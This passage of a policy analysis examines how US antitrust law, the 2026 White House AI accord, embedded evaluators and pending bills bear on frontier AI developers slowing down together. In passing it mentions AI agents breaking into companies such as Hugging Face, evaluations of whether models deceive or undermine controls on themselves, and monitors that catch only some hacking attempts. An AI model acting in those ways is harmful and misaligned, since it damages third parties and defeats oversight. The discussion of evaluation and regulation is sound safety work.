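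Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination in the second step were legally difficult. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that he suggested the US government mediate between the companies, or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

### The replies and the lawsuit

Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei's proposals the same day. Altman also promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. He welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law. He and Amodei may not have disagreed much. Altman was talking about giving the public confidence in safety, and a company can do much of that alone, whereas Amodei wanted the exemption for conversations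 between competitors.

President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy". The investor David Sacks, who had advised Trump on AI, also rejected the proposal. Their opposition made a waiver less likely, though the White House agreed to a voluntary accord with the companies later that month.

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly, making subscriptions worth less. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, they seek an injunction and triple damages, and their complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. It does not claim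 that the companies' safety fears are fake. Their lead lawyer said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety.

September's coverage reported only that the case had been filed. The first important hurdle in a case like this is usually a motion to dismiss, in which the judge decides whether the alleged facts, if true, would amount to an illegal agreement.

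### What the evaluators may see

Anthropic began to carry out the first step on 15 October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work with access like an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. The company can still require them to remove some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

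These terms are better than the old ones. Under the old terms, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had to rely entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have blocked its publication. Anthropic removed nothing from that review, but it heavily redacted METR's November assessment under the new terms. Outsiders therefore had less to check even though the evaluators had more access, probably because the evaluators had seen more secrets. But METR kept the right to disclose whether its findings depended significantly on what Anthropic removed, so readers now have to trust METR's judgement as well, instead of Anthropic's alone.

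OpenAI named its evaluators a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and the access differs between them:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind, called reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.
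- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

This work is useful but narrower than what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety group, as saying that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Employees whom OpenAI has not approved in advance cannot talk substantively with Apollo's team without OpenAI knowing. That may discourage the people with the most worrying information from speaking up, especially since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise"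 that the company wants to abandon quietly.

OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It has also accepted some real limits on its power. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions of its work as essential. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* similarly sets out the conditions under which Transluce's staff will work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds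 Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and thinks it may satisfy the White House accord, but not what Altman pledged on 12 September.

Verification can be difficult even with good access. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of verification is premature because companies rarely make precise, checkable claims about risk, and there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. This objection applies more to safety than to pace. An evaluator inside the company may be able to tell whether it stopped training a model for three months, even without knowing whether the model is safe. That would be enough to enforce some agreements on pace, if developers could legally make them.

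### What counts as an agreement

The main obstacle in the United States is section 1 of the Sherman Act, an antitrust law of 1890. It prohibits every "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade", which courts take to mean unreasonable restraints. Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a company that decides on its own to pause runs little risk, even if it does so under public pressure (Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). The fact that several companies slow down at the same time does not by itself prove an agreement, because each may have reacted separately to the same event, such as the Hugging Face break-in.

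But companies can make an agreement without signing anything. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors asking them to impose restrictions on cheaper cinemas. Each letter named all eight, so each distributor knew that the others had received the same request. The distributors largely complied. The Supreme Court found an illegal agreement, without direct evidence that the distributors had discussed one, because each had joined a plan that it knew involved the others.

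The subscribers who sued the AI companies reason similarly. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance, and describe the deal as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The confirmation came from Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, who said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

The subscribers' case is weakest on what the rivals accepted. The film distributors imposed specific restrictions, whereas Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed a proposal, which is less than committing to a common plan. The case would be much stronger if the subscribers could show that one company held back a model because the others had promised to hold back theirs. Lehane's remark helps them only if the joint work concerned the pace of development and not, say, testing methods.

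They also cite Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were coordinating. If courts accept this reasoning, a company that asks whether its plan is legal will be worse off than one that keeps quiet. That would be a bad result, because a cautious company may ask for a waiver to avoid breaking the law.

The rules on agreements also complicate a public offer to slow down if rivals do, which otherwise looks like an easy step. An offer alone is not an agreement, but a rival's acceptance could make it one, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has treated even unanswered invitations to collude as unlawful. A developer can reduce the risk by addressing its offer to the government and stating what limits it would accept if a law imposed them on every developer.

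### Whether safety can justify an agreement

Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, are illegal *per se*, meaning that the court will not consider any justification. An agreement to stop developing and releasing models looks like a limit on output, so Felstead thinks a court might find it illegal per se.

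The categories leave some room for argument. In a 1984 case about televised college football, the Supreme Court said that it ordinarily condemns limits on output automatically, but it weighed the effects of these limits because a league cannot function without some agreements among its teams. It still struck them down. AI developers could similarly argue that they cannot supply a safe product unless rivals cooperate. The comparison is imperfect because a league cannot exist without common rules, whereas AI companies already sell models without a pacing agreement.

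Even under the rule of reason, an agreement's benefits usually count only if they promote competition. A shared test could qualify if it helps customers compare the safety of different models and choose between them. Preventing a disaster that would mostly harm people other than customers is harder to justify this way.

The leading case is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society forbade its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer, which ruled out competitive bidding. It argued that bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Many products, including cars and medicines, can injure people if their makers skimp on quality, and the Court would not protect the public by letting the makers stop competing.

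Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient about AI because the dangers are catastrophic and fall largely on people who never bought the product. The scale is different, but a badly designed bridge also kills people who did not hire the engineer, and the engineers still lost their case. The ruling left the public with other protection, because legislatures can write building codes and prosecutors can enforce them. Safety limits on competition should therefore generally come from public authorities, not from private agreements between competing companies.

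The details of the agreement also affect its legal risk. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then pause work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. Felstead compares several versions. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is low, but companies have little assurance that others will pause. A pausing agreement signed by all of them provides high assurance but carries high legal risk. A middle option is for each company to sign a separate contract with a common auditor that runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend than a joint agreement, but one company's failed test would still reduce another's output.

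Verification and penalties for cheating make an agreement more effective, but they also make it easier to prove in court. The following table gives a rough guide to the American position:

| What developers do | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| One slows down by its own decision | Low: there is no agreement |
| Each admits outside evaluators on its own terms | Low, if the evaluators do not pass plans between rivals |
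| They share safety research | Moderate: courts would normally weigh the effects |
| Each signs up with a common auditor that can trigger pauses | Uncertain |
| They agree to delay or stop | High: possibly illegal automatically |
| They campaign together for a law that slows everyone | Low, if the campaign is genuine |
| They obey such a law | Very low: the law, not an agreement, restrains them |

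A company's lawyers may advise against an agreement even if they expect to win in court. As an invented example, if a court found that a slowdown had made 30 million subscriptions worth $2 a month less for a year, the loss would be $720 million. The law would triple that to $2.16 billion, and the plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one of the companies. With damages that large, even a small chance of losing can end a negotiation, and the case could take years.

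### Campaigning together for a binding rule

Competitors may lawfully ask the government for a rule that they could not lawfully agree to among themselves. The Supreme Court established this in *Noerr* (1961), where railways had paid for a joint, partly deceptive publicity campaign to obtain laws that would hurt trucking companies. The Court held that the Sherman Act does not apply to attempts to influence legislation, even if the companies hope to damage their competitors. In *Pennington* (1965) it extended the protection to requests made to officials.

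The protection has limits that matter for AI:

- It does not cover a sham, such as filing baseless objections only to delay a rival.
- It covers the request, not a private agreement that companies make to put pressure on the government. In 1990 the Court ruled against lawyers in Washington who had jointly refused to take court-appointed cases until the city paid them more. Developers could not jointly withhold their models until Congress passed a law.
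- A private standards body is not a government. In *Allied Tube* (1988), a maker of steel conduit and its allies recruited 230 people to join such a body and vote to keep a rival plastic product out of its electrical safety code. Many local governments routinely adopted the code, but the Court still refused to protect the scheme.
- A judge may sometimes admit a company's lawful request as evidence about its other conduct, so Amodei's waiver request could still appear at a trial.

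The four defendants can still jointly propose a draft law to Congress that sets testing standards and limits the pace of development. Even the subscribers suing them accept that the defendants may ask for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Felstead thinks the antitrust problem would largely disappear if Congress required developers by law to stop at defined thresholds.

A state legislature could also act. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld a California programme that limited how many raisins growers could sell. The Court assumed that the same limits would have been illegal if the growers had agreed on them among themselves. A state could act despite opposition from the White House, although a federal law could block it.

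Antitrust law therefore narrows the duty to change conditions without removing it. It may make a private agreement on pace too risky to be a reasonable demand, but a developer can still slow down alone, admit evaluators, publish evidence and campaign for a common rule. Anthropic did several of these things. It gave METR access, and three months before the essay it had proposed binding rules for its industry in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, including a requirement that frontier developers regularly engage independent evaluators. OpenAI also endorsed federal requirements, but antitrust law cannot explain why it gave its evaluators less access than its chief executive had promised.

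### Whether the proposal serves the largest companies

Some critics think the request for permission to cooperate is a ruse. Trump has talked of a conspiracy. Sacks made a more specific charge earlier, in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators and of harming start-ups.

The economic worry behind the charge is reasonable. Safety rules often have fixed costs, which weigh more on small companies. If embedded evaluation cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion and 20 per cent of the revenue of one that earns $100 million. An agreement on pace could also preserve the existing ranking, because a company that is ahead stays ahead if everyone slows down equally. Amodei says an advantage of coordinated pacing is that developers would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This makes the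 plan feasible for them, but it would also worry an antitrust lawyer, because the delay might harm customers while the companies kept their positions.

However, a company's self-interest does not make its proposal harmful. DuPont expected to profit from a ban on CFCs, and the ban still protected the ozone layer. Anthropic has also taken steps that a pure ruse would not require, such as letting METR publish conclusions that Anthropic cannot veto. The design of a rule is a better guide to its merits than the motives of its proposers. A rule is more likely to serve the public if it applies only to models above a stated level of danger, so that most start-ups are exempt, and if an independent body decides when a pause begins and ends. The companies should not discuss prices, customers or release plans with each other. Evaluators can help by confirming that a company has slowed down without telling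 its rivals what it is building.

The critics have a stronger case against letting the companies decide this in private. The subscribers' lawyer raised the same objection, and a public law would address it better than a waiver would.

### A waiver, an exemption or guidance

Supporters of a waiver think that uncertainty about antitrust law already prevents useful cooperation. Two developers may want to compare evidence that their models are deceiving evaluators, or discuss how long a fix would take, but their lawyers may stop them because discussing the time needed for a fix touches on release dates. A narrow waiver could allow such talks on conditions, such as having a government official attend and keep a record. The United States did something similar in 2020, when the federal government sponsored an agreement under the Defense Production Act that let competing medical suppliers coordinate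 during the pandemic and gave those who kept to its terms a legal defence against antitrust claims.

A promise from the administration alone would be less useful. The antitrust agencies can decide not to sue, but they cannot stop customers or state governments from suing. Full protection would require an act of Congress.

Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, did not want an exemption from antitrust law. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on 17 November, does not say who gave which answer. Several thought existing law could already distinguish genuine safety work from collusion. One pointed to a "long history" of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety, which *Allied Tube* illustrates. Another expected Congress to write rules that new technology would soon make obsolete. At least one was willing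 to consider an exemption, because explicit coordination without one might gradually weaken competition rules.

The most common answer was that an exemption is unnecessary but guidance would help. A company can already seek guidance by describing a plan to the Justice Department and asking for a *business review letter*, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. Neither prevents a private lawsuit, so a letter would not have stopped the four subscribers from suing. But a favorable letter would remove the threat of a challenge from the agency that issued it, and a judge might find its reasoning persuasive.

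In December 2024, the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They have since opened a public inquiry into replacing the guidelines, and Felstead reports that several submissions include requests to protect AI developers' safety work. He wants new guidelines to explain when courts should weigh the effects of a pausing arrangement instead of condemning it automatically.

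Congress could also start with easier cases, such as sharing information about threats. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have introduced a bill on this. When one developer warns another about an attack, neither sells less and consumers lose nothing. The agencies said in 2014 that sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns if it was properly designed. But a law that only allowed developers to exchange warnings would not let them agree on how fast to develop AI.

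The European Union gives companies somewhat more room to defend an agreement. Article 101 of its main treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but makes an exception for those that improve products or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict no more than necessary, and leave substantial competition in place. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines apply these four conditions to environmental agreements, and allow benefits to a wider group to count if the companies' customers make up a substantial part of it. Customers of AI companies would suffer in a catastrophe along with everyone else, so a pacing agreement might meet the condition on consumer benefit. The companies would still have to prove that the agreement was necessary and that competition survived, and if they were wrong they could face fines of up to 10 per cent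 of their worldwide revenue. The Commission can give informal guidance on novel questions, but its approval would not protect a developer from a lawsuit in California.

### Whether the agencies owe an answer

The antitrust agencies have an official role and the knowledge to say what the law allows, and giving guidance would take them little effort. Uncertainty about the law is a condition they can partly remove, so these are good grounds for a duty to do so, even though the agencies did not create the race.

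The agencies have a duty to answer, but they may answer no. One of the Chamber's experts objected that they have neither the authority nor the expertise to trade competition against safety, and that accepting safety as a reason would invite many others. That is a good reason not to let them approve a slowdown because AI is dangerous. They can still explain which conversations are legal, what information companies must keep from each other, and which arrangements they would challenge. A clear refusal would also be useful, because developers and legislators would then know that only a new law could permit the agreement.

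Speed matters more than usual because a letter that takes a year may arrive after several new generations of models have been released. Another of the experts asked for "prompt (!)" responses. The agencies have offered quick responses before, when they committed in March 2020 to answer requests about pandemic cooperation within seven days of receiving the necessary information.

The Justice Department reviews specific plans, not general complaints that the law is unclear. A developer that blames antitrust law for the lack of cooperation should therefore submit to the department a written proposal for the agreement it wants, including what would trigger a pause and who would verify it.

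## What the United States government has done: the White House accord and the bills in Congress

Congress could remove the antitrust problem by writing the terms of a slowdown into law. Unlike a company, Congress can bind every developer that sells in the country, so a company that obeys the law does not fall behind its competitors.

The government's duty rests on more than its power to act, since a government can do many things that it has no reason to do. Protecting the public from serious harm is part of its job, and American leaders have added to the pressure that companies complain about by urging them to win a race. A government could meet this duty without passing any particular bill, for example if it examined the evidence and reasonably concluded that new rules would do more harm than good.

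The government also consists of several actors with different powers. The president can direct agencies, bring companies together, and sign or veto bills. Congress can pass a law, even over a veto if two-thirds of each house agree. A single member can only write bills, bargain and vote, so a member may fulfill the duty even if no law changes.

### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump now prefers the term "super intelligence" to "AI". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan,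 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

Each company promised four layers of control:

1. *Internal controls* monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from breaking into other systems.
2. *An internal team* checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
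3. *An independent auditor or evaluator* from outside the company makes the same check.
4. *An independent committee of the board* receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord's text says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time (reported in Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

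The accord set no deadlines or penalties and gave no one the power to stop a release. Trump called it "morally binding" and, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), compared it to a constitution. Any sincere promise is morally binding, whether or not a president also signs it, so the phrase mainly means that the companies have no legal obligation. The promise still has some value, because someone who wants Meta to hire an auditor can now hold Zuckerberg to his word instead of having to argue that Meta should hire one.

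The auditor is asked to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended", according to the wording quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. This compares a company's controls only with the company's own intentions. If one developer designs a monitor to catch half of its models' hacking attempts and another designs one to catch 99 per cent, both can pass as long as their monitors perform as designed. Responsible Care's codes in the chemical industry had a similar fault, since they covered management practices and set no level of pollution.

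The first deadlines were set on 3 December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House calling these "minimum internal standards", which suggests that each company will write its own. The companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same date. The commitments remain voluntary and, as *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. But anyone can check on 1 January whether all six companies have hired an auditor, which the September text did not make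 possible.

### Whether the accord makes it pay to be careful

In the simple game with two developers, each gains 2 by racing against a careful rival and 1 by racing against a fast one. A promise can cancel that gain if breaking it is expensive enough. Let L be what a company loses in trust and business when outsiders learn that it broke its promise, and let d be the chance that they find out. Being careful is the better choice whatever the rival does if

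dL > 2

If L is 5, outsiders would have to discover more than 40 per cent of breaches. They could discover fewer, because the accord's auditors report to a committee of the company's own board and not to the public. At 30 per cent, the expected loss is 1.5 and the game becomes chicken, in which one company may race while the other holds back.

Even this calculation is too favorable to the accord, because a developer can comply by setting up all four layers and still train its next model as fast as its chips allow. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, adds that the six companies already followed several of the practices. The accord probably gives a company a reason to complete the remaining ones, which are a small burden compared with a delay, but it gives no company a reason to delay.

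Audits could be more useful alongside a law that made it in each developer's interest to be careful as long as its rival was careful too. Auditors could then provide the necessary trust by telling outsiders what they find.

The administration has another voluntary scheme that may restrain developers more. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. On 2 June 2026 he signed an order creating a voluntary government review of frontier models before release (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*). In late July it was still unclear what counted as a frontier model and whether the review was really voluntary (Hess, 2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*). By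 December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a licensing law would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing.

If companies do wait for the government's consent, the review changes their incentives more than the accord does. But a developer has no clear way to appeal against informal pressure and cannot tell whether officials are equally strict with its rivals, so the arrangement is a poor basis for trust between competitors. The next president could also drop it without anyone's approval.

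### Three bills and a ban

Congress was slow to offer anything stronger. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that by 17 September eleven AI bills had cleared committee in the House and none had reached the floor. In the Senate, Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, John Kennedy was about to introduce a "kill switch" bill and Josh Hawley had a safety bill. Stanciuc (2026) found no timetable for a vote on any of them in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

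By early December there were three detailed proposals for regulating frontier models. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
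| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Release | The government may block a dangerous model | The developer needs approval first | Models must meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary may block them |
| Use inside the company | No testing requirement comparable to SAFE's | No testing requirement comparable to SAFE's | Evaluators test models before internal use too |
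| Speed of development | No direct limit | No direct limit | The government may set limits |

The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original July version, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, sponsored and Trahan, a Democrat, supported. It required audits, risk assessments and incident reports, with duties that varied by the size of the developer, and it set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Trahan's revision lets states go further, but Obernolte has not joined it. The act is the least demanding of the three because it has no binding federal safety standards. It would mostly give the government more information and a way to act on it.

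The MONITOR Act would change who has to act. If the government can block a model but the developer does not need permission, the developer can release it unless an official intervenes. Under a licence, the developer must wait for an official to approve it. Suppose companies finish 30 models a year and the regulator can examine only 10. The other 20 would be released unexamined if the regulator only had a power to block, but held back if they needed a licence. Developers would therefore benefit from a weak regulator under a power to block and from a well-staffed one under licensing.

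The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the bill that deals with the race itself. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests AI models, require companies to keep within limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on the computing power and other inputs they use. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

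The draft's main defect is that most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, although the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost at once. If the bill were enacted in March 2027, companies would not have to meet most of its requirements until September 2028.

Blocking a release is probably the most important sanction in all three proposals. In the simple game, suppose the government blocks a fast developer with probability b, a blocked developer gets nothing, and the other payoffs stay the same. Racing is then worth 8(1 − b) instead of 8 against a careful rival, and 3(1 − b) instead of 3 against a fast one.

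- If b is below 1/4, racing is still the better choice whatever the rival does.
- If b is between 1/4 and 1/3, each developer prefers to be careful if the other is careful, and fast if the other is fast. This is the situation in which audits and trust can decide the outcome.
- If b is above 1/3, being careful is always better.

A regulator can therefore make mistakes and still change behaviour, provided it stops somewhat more than a third of reckless releases. The required rate rises with the payoff from racing alone. If that payoff were 41, the regulator would have to stop more than 85 per cent of reckless releases, which would be very difficult for a new agency that depended on the companies for information.

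Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill would remove the prize for winning the race, whereas the other bills try to make racing less attractive. Gan's model suggests that this can be effective, since risk in the model fell much further when the prize did not depend on speed than under perfect liability. But much depends on which systems the law covers. The libertarian magazine Reason objected in November, in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, that the bill would ban systems people already use. That month, Casar described a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

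### Amodei's five principles

In November, Amodei proposed five elements for any federal law on frontier AI. The fourth concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems that then do the same.

| Principle | Closest match among the federal proposals |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment requirements | The original FRONTIER Act |
| Testing and auditing | All three current proposals |
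| Embedded evaluators | SAFE, with government staff |
| Speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement | SAFE, and Casar's narrower ban |
| Pacing the frontier | SAFE |

Amodei's position had shifted in five months. The plan Anthropic published in June took the Federal Aviation Administration as its model. Qualified outsiders would test models above a certain amount of computing power for the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release, with safeguards against political favouritism. The plan set no limit on the pace of AI development, and it reserved tougher measures for a time when the dangers of AI were more like those of nuclear material than those of aeroplanes.

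Amodei may want developers to face less liability than they would under the SAFE draft. According to Mowshowitz, he would keep existing law, under which companies pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, and he would not let a company escape liability merely because it had complied with the new rules. Under existing law, someone whose computers an AI agent damages gets nothing if the developer took reasonable care. A rule that made the developer pay in any case would put the cost on the party that profits, and courts would not have to decide what reasonable care means for a technology nobody fully understands. But it might also make a careful developer pay for accidents it could not have prevented.

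Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, so his fifth principle does not amount to the Sanders ban. Principles are also much easier to support than bills. The draft law that leaked from Anthropic in October was weaker than these principles in important respects. The company can show that it stands by the principles rather than the draft by endorsing a bill that contains the last two principles.

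### The rules developers already have to obey

While Congress debated, three states and the European Union passed laws that cover all large developers in their markets.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who warn of danger. A company that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so its voluntary promises are legally binding for as long as they stay in the framework. But the company writes the framework and can weaken it later if it publishes the change with its reasons. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause shows how large such a change can be. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that California's choices in carrying out the law will affect AI policy in the rest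 of the country and abroad.

New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's. Its obligations are due to begin on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident and can face penalties of up to $3 million for each repeated violation. Illinois passed its own transparency law in 2026, with Anthropic's support.

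The European Union requires more. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market. Companies that released models before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make them comply.

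For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, California's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, while the European maximum is $600 million. Neither is certain to outweigh the gains from being first, but only the European penalty is large enough that a company's board would probably discuss it. The European power to withdraw a model resembles the power to block in the American bills, though it covers only one market. A company could still release the model elsewhere and use it internally to build the next one.

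These laws weaken the claim that common rules for AI are impossible, because the companies did not leave California or stop selling in Europe when the rules arrived. But the rules make the race easier to see without slowing it much. None of the state laws sets a level of risk that a model may not exceed, and neither they nor the European rules limit the pace of development.

### What a regulator can owe

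Agencies have less freedom than legislatures. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide questions of vast economic and political significance. The Federal Trade Commission could not require every frontier developer to get a licence without new authority from Congress. If "ought" implies "can", it has no duty to do so. It can still have a duty to use the powers it has, explain how it will use them, and tell Congress which powers it lacks.

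In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported this in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, and said the inquiry had begun in the summer. The FTC reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and told Axios that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. After signing the accord, Trump listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that would deal with bad actors. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that he left out the FTC.

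The FTC is relying on an old law against unfair and deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The agency has extended this law to a new technology before. After hackers repeatedly stole customers' data from the hotel company Wyndham, the FTC treated the company's poor security as unfair, and a federal appeals court upheld the agency's authority to do so in 2015.

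The same law could make the White House accord partly enforceable. If a company told its customers that an independent auditor checks its models when none does, it might be deceiving them, and the FTC could take it to court. However, this approach covers only the promises a company makes, so a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. The FTC also generally cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind. It usually has to obtain an order, and then it can fine the company for breaking that order.

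An FTC order also has to be precise. In 2018 another appeals court threw out an order that told the medical laboratory LabMD to make its data security reasonable, because the order did not specify what the company had to do or stop doing. A court could throw out an order to make AI models reasonably safe for the same reason. The agency therefore has a practical reason, as well as a moral one, to publish guidance on what evidence a developer needs before it calls a model safe.

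The FTC can also learn things that outsiders cannot. Anthropic could redact METR's assessment, but a developer cannot refuse a valid subpoena just because the answer would be embarrassing. The FTC must keep trade secrets confidential, but it can also use a separate power to study an industry and publish general findings. Such a study would help Congress more than a settlement with one company would.

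Asking for new powers may be worthwhile even if it achieves nothing. In 2000 the FTC told Congress that self-regulation had not protected privacy online and recommended a law, but Congress never passed a general one. Once the FTC had explained what it could not do, responsibility for the gap lay mainly with Congress, which had the power to close it.

An agency can also abuse broad powers and vague standards. Anthropic has quarrelled openly with the administration, so an investigation of Anthropic alone could look like punishment for its views. The FTC can reduce that suspicion by asking every frontier developer the same questions.

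### The case against regulating now

Many people who accept that AI is dangerous think that Congress should wait. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central authorities lack the scattered knowledge needed for good economic decisions. The Collingridge dilemma is that people can rarely foresee a technology's effects until it has become hard to control. Anthropic cited both to explain why, until 2026, it asked only for transparency, since a detailed law written in 2023 might have imposed useless paperwork and missed the real dangers.

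That position was reasonable in 2023 but is weaker now that AI agents have broken into real companies, and the second half of Collingridge's dilemma has always been an argument for acting early. But the problem of knowledge remains. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are developing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A law that required models to pass a test could certify a dangerous model because the test was out of date. This is a reason not to write tests into a statute, but it is a much weaker objection to emergency powers, incident reports and access for inspectors, which stay useful when the tests change.

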